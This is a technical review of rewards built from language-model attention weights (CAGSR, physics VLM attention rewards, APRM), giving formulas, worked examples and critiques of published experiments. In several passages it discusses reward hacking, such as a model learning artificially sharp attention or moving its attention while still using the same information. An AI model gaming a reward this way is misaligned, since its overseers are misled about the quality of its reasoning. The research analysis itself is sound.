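The trainer starts by marking the salient tokens of the prompt. These can be names, or words with a high inverse document frequency, which means that few documents contain them. While the model writes a response, software records the cross-attention weights in the last one or three decoder layers and averages them over layers and heads. Let $a_{tj}$ be the averaged weight on prompt token $j$ while the model writes response token $t$. The response has $T$ tokens, and $S$ is the set of salient tokens, with $|S|$ members. Then

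$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{T\,|S|} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j \in S} a_{tj}$$

$$\text{focus} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{j} a_{tj} \ln a_{tj}$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the attention at token $t$, in units called nats. It is 0 when one prompt token receives all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ tokens share the weight equally. Focus is the negative of the average entropy, so sharper attention scores higher. A third term penalises repetition by counting n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, that occur more than once in the response. The reward is the weighted sum

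$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{coverage} + \beta \cdot \text{focus} - \gamma \cdot \text{repetition}$$

and a preliminary search over settings led Kiruluta and colleagues to $\alpha = 1.0$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1.0$.

Training uses PPO. For each prompt the model samples four responses, and the value network predicts a single baseline for the prompt, so every token of a response gets the same advantage. CAGSR is therefore a response-level reward, like the outcome reward, although it comes from data recorded at every token.

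The attention score is an unusual reward because it depends on the model's parameters as well as on the text. The policy gradient makes responses more likely if their attention scored well, but it does not directly adjust the attention weights to raise the score. Each update still changes the attention, so the same response can get a different reward a few updates later, whereas an answer check always gives the same text the same reward.

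### One score worked by hand

Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the response has two, and the second and fourth prompt tokens are salient. The attention weights are (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2) for the first response token and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6) for the second. The salient tokens receive a total of 0.8 in each row, so coverage is (0.8 + 0.8)/(2 × 2), or 0.4. Each row has an entropy of 1.09 nats. If nothing repeats, the reward is 0.4 − 0.5 × 1.09, or about −0.14.

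Other attention patterns over the same four tokens give these scores:

| Attention in both rows | Coverage | Mean entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.14 |
| Equal on all four tokens | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.44 |
| Half on token 2, half on token 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.15 |
| All on token 2 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| All on token 1, which is not salient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest reward goes to a response that puts no weight on one of the two salient tokens. Despite its name, coverage only adds up the weight on salient tokens, and weight on token 2 counts as much as weight on token 4. Even the response in the last row, which attends only to an irrelevant token, scores higher than the original example, because it loses 0.4 in coverage but avoids an entropy penalty of 0.54.

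### Results on short responses

Kiruluta and colleagues tested CAGSR on an encoder-decoder model with about 1.3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on written examples and then applied reinforcement learning. One dataset held 10,000 simple questions with short factual answers. The other held 5,000 instructions, such as brainstorming, explaining something or writing a short composition. They compared CAGSR with fine-tuning alone and with two learned reward models, one trained on automatic "good" and "bad" labels and the other on human preferences for 1,000 prompts. On the instruction test set, the results were:

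| Training | Relevance (0 to 1) | ROUGE-L | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.72 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| Automatic labels | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.5 |
| CAGSR | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| Limited human preferences | 0.87 | 0.44 | 4.0 |

Relevance is a classifier's score for whether a response is on topic, and ROUGE-L measures how much wording a response shares with a reference. Without any labels, CAGSR closed 0.11 of the 0.15 gap in relevance between a model trained without reinforcement learning and one trained on limited human preferences. Relevance is the measure most likely to benefit from CAGSR, since a response whose attention keeps returning to the prompt's rare words will probably mention them. The human ratings are better evidence of quality, and CAGSR raised them by 0.5 points out of a possible 0.8.

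The test set had about 500 prompts, and the comparison has no margins of error. Kiruluta and colleagues also report that removing any one of the three terms made the results worse, but they give no figures. The experiment supports using attention to keep short responses on topic, but none of its tasks required a long calculation. The researchers left chains of thought to later work, in which they extended the score to individual steps.

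### The missing 48

In the pens problem, the salient tokens would be the numbers 12, 4, 9 and 3. The second step of the chain, "Giving away 9 leaves 39," needs the 9 from the question and the 48 from the model's own first step. In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder retrieves the 48 through self-attention. CAGSR uses only cross-attention, so the more important of the two lookups has no effect on the score.

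Kiruluta and colleagues write that the method also suits decoder-only models, but there a trainer would have to use the self-attention weights on the prompt. In the earlier example of a head about to write 39, the 9 received a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the small weights on other numbers, the token 39 contributes 0.3/4 = 0.075 to coverage. A head that put 0.3 on each of 12, 4 and 9 would contribute 0.225, three times as much. That head would be going back to the question to multiply 4 by 12 again, although the model has already written the product. The reward thus discourages the model from reusing its earlier results.

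The trainer could imitate cross-attention by rescaling the prompt's attention weights to add up to 1. But then a head that gave the prompt 1% of its attention could score as well as one that gave it 90%, and attention to the 48 would still not count towards the score.

Adding the model's own results to the salient set is a more promising fix, but a fixed set doesn't account for each step needing different numbers. The division step needs 39 and 3, but if 48 is also in the set, attending to 48 during the division would earn as much reward as attending to 39. To reward attention only to the right numbers, the trainer would need to know which earlier results each step depends on, and working that out is most of the task of checking the solution.

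A model can predict most tokens in a chain without attending to a salient token. For example, "away" follows from "Giving" just before it. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model solving grade-school problems. They found that the heads that specialise in nearby text attended to the last few tokens within a familiar phrase, and further back at the start of a new one. CAGSR averages coverage over every token, so it rewards attention to 12, 4, 9 and 3 even while the model is completing a stock phrase.

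The focus term has a related problem with steps that combine several facts. A step that needs two numbers and splits its attention equally between them has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A step that adds five numbers and attends to them equally has an entropy of 1.61 nats, so its penalty is more than twice as large, even though the attention may be perfect in both cases.

### Terms that lose their balance

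Coverage is at most $1/|S|$, because the weights in one row add up to at most 1 and the total on the salient tokens is divided by $|S|$. Entropy can reach $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the context, so the gap between the two maximums widens as problems get longer. In an encoder-decoder model, $n$ is the length of the prompt and stays fixed while the model writes. But the attention must include the chain for the 48 to count, and $n$ then grows with every token.

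With weights of 1.0 on coverage and 0.5 on focus, the largest possible values are:

| Context | Salient tokens | Largest coverage reward | Largest entropy penalty | Penalty divided by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 20 tokens | 4 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 6 |
| 1,000 tokens | 4 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 14 |
| 8,550 tokens | 40 | 0.025 | 4.53 | 181 |

The last row is for a 100-token prompt followed by a chain of 8,450 tokens, as in earlier examples, and we assume that 40 numbers and results count as salient. At that length, the reward depends almost entirely on sharpness.

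This also biases training towards short chains. Suppose the prompt has 40 tokens and attention is spread evenly over all tokens so far. The average entropy is about 4.2 nats over a chain of 60 tokens and 6.1 nats over a chain of 1,000. The longer chain's reward is about 0.93 lower because of length alone, nearly four times the most that coverage could add with four salient tokens. PPO's baseline can't remove this difference, because CAGSR computes the baseline from the prompt, which is the same for both chains. Real attention is far less even, so the difference would be smaller, but it would still favour short chains.

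How quickly real attention spreads out depends on the head. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that it must spread out eventually. The softmax is the formula that turns raw scores into attention weights. If the highest and lowest raw scores differ by at most $\delta$, then with the usual temperature of 1 every weight satisfies

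$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le a_{tj} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

A transformer with a finite vocabulary can produce attention scores only within a bounded range, $\delta$, so every attention weight shrinks towards 0 as the number of tokens $n$ grows. In Google's Gemma 2B model, $\delta$ averaged 5.69 across heads when measured on about 4,000 tokens of code. A head with that range can give no token in a context of 8,550 more than about 3.5% of its attention. The largest measured $\delta$ was 14.78, and a head with that range could stay sharp over millions of tokens. At today's chain lengths, the limit therefore severely restricts typical heads but does not affect the sharpest ones in practice.

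This spread of attention also causes problems outside rewards, and developers are working to reduce it. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the reason models fail to find the right document among very many. One remedy multiplies the raw attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length. This change would lower a model's attention entropy on long inputs, so focus weights tuned on one model would not transfer to another.

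The trainer can rescale coverage and entropy to lie between 0 and 1 by multiplying coverage by $|S|$ and dividing entropy by $\ln n$. In the four-token example, coverage becomes 0.80 and entropy 0.79. Rescaling would keep the meaning of the weights roughly the same at any length, but the score would still leave out the 48, or reward attention to it at the wrong moments.

### Restating results, and getting them wrong

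A model often repeats a result when it moves to the next step. It might write, "That makes 48 pens. From 48 pens she gives away 9, leaving 39 pens. Splitting 39 pens among 3 friends gives 13 pens each." If we count words as tokens and ignore punctuation, this text has 23 pairs of consecutive words. "48 pens" and "39 pens" each occur twice, so 2 of the 23 pairs are repeats and the penalty is 0.087, about a third of the largest possible coverage reward. The penalty makes sense for a short composition, where repetition is usually a fault, but in a long chain it is useful to restate a number next to the operation that uses it. Checking a result is also penalised, since "39 + 9 = 48" repeats numbers and phrases on purpose.

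The most serious gap is that the score does not check the arithmetic. After writing "Giving away 9 leaves", the model computes its attention before the sampling rule picks 39 or 41, so the attention weights for that token are the same in the correct chain and the wrong one. The two chains therefore get the same score up to and including the mistake, unless one number happens to repeat a phrase.

The scores can differ afterwards, because 41 becomes input to later tokens. A model might attend differently when 41 does not divide evenly by 3, and a trained scorer could in principle detect this, but CAGSR has no term for it. If attention to 41 in the wrong chain is as steady as attention to 39 in the correct chain, both get the same reward. Coverage and focus are also not differences in a potential function, so adding them to an outcome reward can change which chain is best. With CAGSR's weights,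 the entropy penalty on a long chain can exceed the whole difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer.

### Attention sinks

Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the sequence, whatever the text says. This token, called an attention sink, is usually a marker for the start of the text and has no meaning of its own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that softmax forces each head's weights to add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. It also cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

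Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found an even larger share in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the first token. About 80% of the model's heads gave that token an average weight of more than 0.3. They argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much each layer of attention mixes information between positions, and too much mixing makes the positions hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, a change to one word of the input spread much further through the model when they removed the start marker than when they kept it.

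One attention head shows why a weight is a poor measure of what a token contributes. The head attended sharply to the previous token when that token was an apostrophe, and otherwise attended to the start marker. The start marker had the smallest value vector of all, so even a large weight on it added almost nothing, and the head was in effect switched off. Its weights alone would suggest that the start marker was the most important token in the text.

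CAGSR can give an idle head, whose attention goes mostly to a sink, a higher score than a working head. In a context of 1,000 tokens, an idle head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the start marker and spreads the other 0.2 evenly has an entropy of 1.88 nats. The working head in the pens problem puts 0.5 on the 48 and 0.3 on the 9. If it also spreads its remaining 0.2 evenly, its entropy is 2.41 nats. With four salient tokens, the idle head scores about −0.94 and the working head about −1.13.

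A trainer can drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights, but this magnifies the small leftover weights in idle heads, by a factor of five in the example above. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would be better, though it requires reading more data from the model. Treating the sink as pure noise may also be wrong. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews the competing explanations, including a recent one that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. The measurements above come from decoder-only models, so they do not show how large the problem was in the encoder-decoder model that CAGSR was tested on, although Barbero and colleagues note that similar idle patterns appear in encoders.

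### Averaging over heads

CAGSR averages attention weights across heads before it computes the entropy, which can make focused attention look scattered. If four heads each put all their weight on a different needed token, every head has an entropy of 0. The average gives each token a weight of 0.25 and has an entropy of 1.39 nats, the same as a single head that spreads its weight evenly over the four. The score is therefore lower when the heads split the needed tokens between them.

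Computing the entropy of each head separately avoids this, but not every head is useful. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes heads whose entropy stays below about 0.00001 whatever the model is writing, and others whose entropy varies from token to token. The first group adds the same amount to every response's score, so it can't help the trainer distinguish better responses from worse ones. Only the second group could provide a signal, and the useful heads in it differ from model to model.

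Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measured which heads to trust. In one example, a small model answered a question about the distances of a kicker's field goals in a football report. One head attended to the three distances in the report, while two others attended to unrelated words. The researchers removed random parts of the input in a set of training examples and recorded how far the probability of the model's output fell. They then learned a coefficient for every head, so that the weighted sum of attention predicted those falls. The influence of a source $s$, such as a sentence, is

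$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the output, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient. Once trained, the formula identified influential text about as well as methods that remove pieces of every new input, and cost several times less. It also worked when the sources were a model's own reasoning and the output was its final answer. Plain averages over heads were often quite inaccurate.

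So the weights do contain information about what a model uses, but extracting it takes experiments on that particular model. Reinforcement learning also keeps changing the model, so coefficients learned at the start may need refitting during training.

### Attention to instructions during long reasoning

Coverage is more plausible as a reward when the prompt contains instructions that the model must obey until the end, such as a word limit. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions when they reason first. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, 13 of 14 models did worse with a chain of thought. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The models often planned the content but missed a simple constraint, or added a helpful remark that broke it.

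To look for a cause, the researchers measured the average attention on the constraint's tokens while the model wrote its answer. This measure is nearly the same as CAGSR's coverage if the constraint's tokens are treated as the salient ones. Attention to the constraint was usually lower after reasoning than without it. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it fell most on prompts where reasoning had made the answer worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

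Part of that fall occurs because a chain adds tokens that compete for the same total attention weight. The larger fall in the failed cases is better evidence that attention matters, although it is still a correlation. Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions, but *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that accuracy on constraints declined steadily as chains got longer. In that study, repeating the constraint at the end of the chain helped. Prompt coverage would not count attention to that copy, because it lies outside the prompt.

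Longer reasoning can also increase attention to instructions. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) lengthened the reasoning of a model that reasons about images and found that attention to the image fell while attention to the instruction rose. The model relied more on language and less on what the picture contained, so its grounding got worse as its attention to the prompt's text increased. A reward for coverage would need to include the image, and a trainer would have to know in advance which parts of the input the model might neglect.

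### Does attention explain the output?

A reward based on attention assumes that the attention weights at least partly reflect how the model reached its output. Researchers have argued about this since 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

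Neither held up well. On film reviews, ranking words by attention and ranking them by how strongly they affected the output gave a correlation of about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. On newsgroup posts, the correlation was about 0.1. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other attention weights that favoured "was" and got virtually the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

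Serrano and Smith later found similar results with a simpler intervention, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). When they set the highest attention weight to zero, the prediction often didn't change. But the words with the highest weights generally affected the output more than those with the lowest, so attention was a weak guide but better than none.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained network had produced the alternatives. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news dataset, a network with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, which helps explain why changing the weights had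 little effect there.

They then tested whether learned weights are useful outside the network that produced them, by giving them to a much simpler network that reads each word on its own. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the simple network scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention. The differences in attention were less extreme than in the hand-made examples, and the resulting weights were less useful to the simple network on three of four tasks. This suggests that ordinary training gives attention some real meaning, at least on tasks that need attention.

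Recent work on reasoning models adds evidence for both sides. Li, Dong and colleagues scored each token in a chain by the attention it received from later tokens, using only heads that look far back. They replaced tokens in 70 mathematics problems and let the model continue. After a change to a high-scoring token, the new text shared 53% of its content words with the original, compared with 63% after a change to a low-scoring one. They then used such scores to weight an outcome reward. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) intervened on attention itself. Replacing only the first token of a partly written chain changed how long the model went on reasoning, and blocking later tokens' attention to that token removed much of the effect, so some attention links do cause changes in the output.

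For a reward, though, the attention weights must stay informative as training changes them, which is a much harder condition to meet. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes work in which an extra training term moved attention away from chosen words while the model kept its accuracy, apparently by still using the same information. Kiruluta and colleagues warn of this kind of reward hacking, in which a model learns artificially spiky attention without writing better text. They suggest a minimum entropy, which would limit how sharp the attention can get, but a model could still direct it at convenient tokens. CAGSR's gradient affects attention only indirectly, so such hacking may develop more slowly than in a model trained directly on the attention weights.

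A trainer can directly measure how much each step influenced the rest. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this by removing one step at a time from a finished chain and recording how much the log-probability of each later step changes. The method needs about one pass through the model for each step and each sentence of the question. On grade-school problems, its importance scores predicted the model's behaviour up to 15–30% better than an earlier technique that masks sentences.

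Even a perfect measure of influence would be a poor reward on its own. In the chain with the mistake 48 − 9 = 41, the 41 is harmful because it has a large influence on the final answer of 14.

### The cost of reading the weights

Fast software for language models doesn't keep the attention weights. Most of it uses flash attention, which processes the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps running totals. This produces exactly the same output as ordinary attention without storing the full table of weights, which is much of the reason it is fast. Li, Dong and colleagues found that neither vLLM, which they used to generate text, nor Megatron, which they used for training, made the weights available. They ran a third copy of the model with ordinary attention, passed each finished response through it once, and saved the weights from five layers. A single pass over a finished response takes little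 compute compared with the thousands of passes needed to generate it, but the extra copy takes memory and the trainer must update it after every training step.

Capturing attention weights during generation either slows it down or requires new low-level code. In *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement* (2025), Kiruluta and colleagues report that sampling responses was three to five times slower with standard code that returns the weights than with optimised engines. They rewrote parts of one such engine, vLLM, to copy the weights into ordinary memory as it generated, which added about 5 milliseconds per batch. The memory needed grows with the length of the earlier text multiplied by the length of the response. When the earlier text exceeded about 1,024 tokens, they discarded tokens that seemed unimportant or replaced the older ones with summaries.

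Storing the attention weights for a long chain takes a lot of memory. A response of 8,450 tokens to a 100-token prompt involves about 36.5 million weights per head. Only 0.8 million of these are on the prompt, so a score that ignores the chain needs 43 times less storage than one that includes it. With 1,280 heads and two bytes per weight, the full set takes about 94 gigabytes for one response. Saving a single layer of 32 heads would take 2.3 gigabytes. Custom code could avoid most of this by adding up the coverage and entropy as it goes and discarding the weights, but the trainer would then have to choose the salient tokens and heads before generation.

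Newer designs make the attention weights harder to define. Sparse attention, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, gives weight only to selected parts of the earlier text. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes several versions, some with a fixed number of blocks and some with a variable one. If the selection step leaves out the block with the 9, coverage of the 9 is zero, even if an earlier layer has copied the number elsewhere. *DashAttention* (2026) also notes that attention restricted to $k$ tokens has an entropy of at most $\ln k$, however long the text is. With 64 tokens that limit is 4.16 nats, while ordinary attention over 8,550 tokens can reach 9.05. The restriction would partly fix CAGSR's length problem, but the trainer would have to retune the score's weights for each design.

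Linear attention goes further and never computes a weight for each earlier token. It replaces the exponential $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)$ with a product $\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to each vector. The model can then add every new key and value to one running summary of fixed size:

$$M_i = M_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\, v_i^{\top}$$

To write the next token, a linear-attention model multiplies $\phi(q_i)$ by this summary, in which the contributions of the 48 and the 9 are already mixed. A trainer can reconstruct the individual products by saving all the queries and keys, but this loses the efficiency that linear attention was meant to provide. Some versions also let old entries fade or overwrite them, which can make the reconstructed weights negative. Entropy is undefined for negative weights, so the focus term cannot be computed in those cases.

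## Experiments with attention rewards on multi-step problems

In June 2025, Kiruluta and colleagues extended CAGSR from short responses to dialogues and chains of thought. The new version counts attention to the model's own earlier steps, so the 48 in the pens problem can affect the score. Accuracy rose on mathematical word problems, but the experiment did not compare the method with an outcome reward. Other groups tested attention rewards in 2026, and most used them alongside an answer reward, not in place of one.

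### CAGSR with the chain included

The extension treats each part of a chain as a turn in a conversation. Before the model writes step $u$, it receives the history $H_u$ as input, which contains the question and all earlier steps. The score for the step is

$$R_u = \alpha \cdot \text{coverage}_u + \beta \cdot \text{focus}_u - \gamma \cdot \text{repetition}_u$$

Coverage and focus keep their old formulas but now include every token of the history. Repetition is the share of the step's n-grams that already occur somewhere in the history. Training uses PPO, and the advantage of step $u$ is

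$$A_u = \sum_{v \ge u} \lambda_v R_v - V(H_u)$$

where $\lambda_v$ is the weight of step $v$ and $V$ is the value network's prediction. Each step gets credit for its own score and for the scores that follow it. Different parts of a chain can therefore get different advantages, which the original CAGSR did not allow.

Reading the attention after every token would be slow, so Kiruluta and colleagues score blocks of five tokens. If we count words as tokens, the pens solution splits like this:

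> 4 boxes of 12 make | 48 pens. Giving away 9 | leaves 39. Shared among 3 | friends, that is 13 each.

The first block ends just before the product. The third block contains the result of the subtraction and the start of the division, so its score covers parts of two calculations.

The trainer still has to choose the salient tokens. For chains of thought, Kiruluta and colleagues suggest using key facts and intermediate conclusions from earlier steps, but they give no rule for finding them or for deciding which ones a particular step needs.

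### Accuracy on word problems

The experiments used an encoder-decoder model with about 1.3 billion parameters and a set of 10,000 word problems with human-written solutions. A tenth of the problems were kept for testing. The model first learned from the written solutions, then sampled up to eight candidates at a time. The reward used attention from only the last decoder layer.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct steps | Human rating of clarity (1 to 5) |
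|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Reward model trained on automatic labels | 0.66 | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Original CAGSR, applied to each step | 0.68 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| Extended CAGSR | 0.71 | 0.68 | 3.8 |
| Reward model trained on limited human labels | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.1 |

The 10-percentage-point gain over no reinforcement learning is too large to be due to chance in the selection of the 1,000 test problems. The 3-point gain over the original CAGSR is less certain, because the difference between two accuracies near 0.7 on a test set of that size has a standard error of about 2 points, if we treat the two results as independent. The paper gives margins of 0.01 to 0.02 for its accuracies but does not explain how they were calculated.

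The dataset includes the correct answers, so the trainers could have used an outcome reward with almost no extra effort. Without a comparison to that reward, the results don't show whether attention is worth using when answers are available. They also don't show whether attention to earlier steps caused the improvement. Kiruluta and colleagues removed the history from the coverage term in one test and the entropy floor in another, but they report the effects only for dialogue, where quality scores fell by 1 and 2 points.

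The chains were also very short, with about 20 reasoning tokens before the answer. The pens solution above already has 20 words. The 8,450-token response mentioned earlier is more than 400 times as long as these chains, and the problems with entropy and attention sinks grow with length.

Some details of the paper make it hard to know exactly what Kiruluta and colleagues ran. They identify their modified version of the vLLM software only by the tag "abc123", which looks like a placeholder. They also describe two different targets for the value network, the remaining reward from each step in one place and the reward of the best candidate in another. Their reference list gives the wrong authors and title for the vLLM paper, which is by Kwon and colleagues (2023) and is cited correctly in the physics study *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee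 and Horawalavithana, 2026). These problems don't prove the accuracies wrong, but another group should reproduce them before anyone relies on them.

### Does the extended reward favour correct reasoning?

The reward gives the final answer a weight of $\lambda = 2$ and every other step a weight of 1. This weight multiplies an attention score, which does not measure whether the answer is correct, although Kiruluta and colleagues say that the doubling makes the model emphasise correctness.

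The repetition term can even favour the wrong answer. Suppose a chain ends with "which makes 13 pens each" and the model then answers "13 pens each". If the term counts pairs of words, both pairs in the answer already occur in the history, so repetition is 1. For "14 pens each", which contradicts the chain, repetition is 0.5. With the original repetition weight of 1.0, doubled for the answer, the contradictory answer scores one point higher.

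In the experiment, setting the answer's weight back to 1 lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. That is less than the standard error of the comparison, so the drop is weak evidence that the extra weight helps.

The entropy floor has a different problem. Kiruluta and colleagues noticed that a model could raise its coverage by attending only to a few early tokens. To prevent this, their reward substitutes a minimum value whenever the attention entropy falls below it. They write that this forces the model to spread its attention, but it only removes the extra reward for concentrating attention further once entropy reaches the minimum.

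If all the attention goes to the 48, the entropy is 0 nats, and if it is split equally between the 48 and the 9, the entropy is 0.69. A floor of 1.0 raises both values to 1.0, so with a weight of 0.5 on focus, both patterns lose 0.5. Coverage is also the same if both tokens are salient, so the reward doesn't favour attending to the 9 as well. With a floor of 0.5, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.35, and attending to the 48 alone still scores higher. To make attention spread out, the reward would have to fall when entropy dropped below the floor.

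The floor also rises by a fixed amount with each step, while the largest possible entropy grows only with the logarithm of the history's length. Suppose the floor starts at 0.5 nats and rises by 0.1 per block, and the question has 100 tokens. After about 275 tokens of reasoning, the floor exceeds the largest possible entropy, and from then on the focus term is the same whatever the model attends to. The 20-token chains in the experiment were too short for this to happen unless the floor rose much faster.

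The reward sums the block scores, so it depends on the chain's length. If every block and the answer score −0.3, and the answer counts twice, a chain of four blocks gets −1.8 and a chain of eight gets −3.0. The original CAGSR averaged over tokens, so length affected it only through the size of the context. With the sum, a model whose attention is the same in every block can raise its reward by writing fewer blocks. The value network does not remove this bias. It predicts an average over the ways a chain might continue, so a chain that stops early does better than predicted and gets a positive advantage for stopping. If the weights made typical scores positive, the sum would reward extra blocks instead.

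### Attention to images in physics problems

Lilienthal and colleagues tested an attention reward with and without an answer reward. They used GRPO with groups of eight responses to train two vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. The models were Gemma 4 E2B, with roughly 5 billion parameters, and Molmo 2, with roughly 7 billion. The researchers trained them on about 2,000 physics problems with diagrams from the PhyX dataset and tested them on another 984.

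Their attention reward needs no labels. For each token of the response, it takes the last layer's attention to the image, averages it over heads, and rescales it so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. Let $b_p$ be the rescaled attention at pixel $p$, and let $F$ be the set of pixels that are not white. The score for the token is

$$\frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{p \in F} b_p$$

and the reward is the average over all tokens. It is therefore a response-level reward, even though the model writes a chain of thought.

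The paper describes the score as the fraction of attention on the drawing, but the formula divides by the area of the drawing, not by the total attention. Suppose the drawing covers ten equal patches. If the model attends only to the patch with the label it needs, the score is 0.1. If it attends equally to all ten, the score is 1.0. The score therefore favours attention spread over the whole drawing, whereas CAGSR's focus term favours sharp attention.

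The accuracies on PhyX, with standard deviations over three training runs, were:

| Reward | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.7% ± 0.2 | 5.7% ± 0.5 |
| Format | 7.1% ± 4.1 | 4.5% ± 0.7 |
| Format and attention | 5.3% ± 4.4 | 4.5% ± 1.2 |
| Format and answer | 18.3% ± 3.3 | 8.5% ± 2.1 |
| Format, answer and attention | 17.1% ± 1.2 | 9.7% ± 1.3 |

The format reward is given for putting the reasoning, answer, unit and physical principle in the right tags. Adding an attention reward to it did not improve either model. When correct answers were also rewarded, adding the attention reward lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Gemma 4 and raised it by 1.2 points on Molmo 2. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The untrained models were prompted not to reason, so the improvement over them is partly due to the change of prompt.

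Results by type of problem were just as mixed. The attention reward raised Molmo 2's accuracy on five of six reasoning types, including spatial relations (from 10.8% to 13.5%). Gemma 4's accuracy fell on five of the six, including spatial relations (from 19.6% to 17.3%). On physics questions from two other benchmarks, both models did about as well with the attention reward as without it.

Computing the reward required one extra pass over each finished response. Lilienthal and colleagues estimate that this added about 10% to the time per training step, but their timings varied so much that the true increase could be close to zero.

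### Noise and random masks

To find out what the attention reward was doing, Lilienthal and colleagues ran two sets of controls on Molmo 2. Accuracy pooled over all three benchmarks was 10.7% without the attention reward and 11.5% with it.

In one set of experiments, Lilienthal and colleagues added random noise to the attention map before computing the reward. Accuracy fell to 6.6% with a little noise, 5.5% with more and 4.8% with the most. They conclude that the benefit depends on the reward reflecting the model's real attention. But the result mainly shows that a noisy reward does harm, since all three accuracies are well below the 10.7% of the model trained without any attention reward. A reward can do harm when noisy even if it has no benefit without the noise.

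GRPO's advantage calculation probably explains part of the damage. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the attention score. Suppose four responses score 0.30 and four score 0.31. GRPO rescales these scores to advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half the answers had been correct and half wrong. In a related set of runs on the same problems, all responses had the same correctness score in 60% to 78% of groups. If the attention term is noisy, a large part of each update would push the model in a random direction.

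The other set of controls used real attention but replaced the drawing with random patches of the image, either with the same total area as the drawing or with 10%, 25% or 50% of the patches. Each image kept the same random patches throughout training. Accuracy was between 11.4% and 12.1%, about the same as with the real drawing.

The random patches were unrelated to the physics, so the reward's small effect cannot depend on directing attention to the drawing. On spatial problems, the real drawing gave 13.5% and random patches of the same area gave 10.2%. But random patches covering 25% and 50% of the image reached 13.5% and 14.3% in one run each. Lilienthal and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the spatial gain to the content of the drawing. Both sets of controls also gave the answer and attention rewards only when the format was correct, so they may not match the main runs exactly.

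Rewarding other features of the reasoning did not help either. The researchers trained both models on a rubric in which a language model also judged the physical principle, the unit and the derivation. Molmo 2's score for principles rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and its score for units from 0.70 to 0.86, but its correctness stayed near 0.06.

### A trained network that reads attention

CAGSR and the physics reward score attention patterns with fixed formulas. In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score them by learning from examples. Their Attention Process Reward Model (APRM) has about 46 million parameters. Its inputs are the language model's attention and its hidden states, which are the vectors the language model computes at each token position.

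APRM first averages the attention over heads and the last few layers. It combines each token's final hidden state with those of the tokens it attended to, then condenses the chain into 64 vectors that Han and colleagues call concepts, each a weighted mixture of tokens. It uses the same weights to turn the table of attention between tokens into a smaller table of attention between concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest links from each concept. A small graph network passes information along these links, and a final layer produces a single number, $s$.

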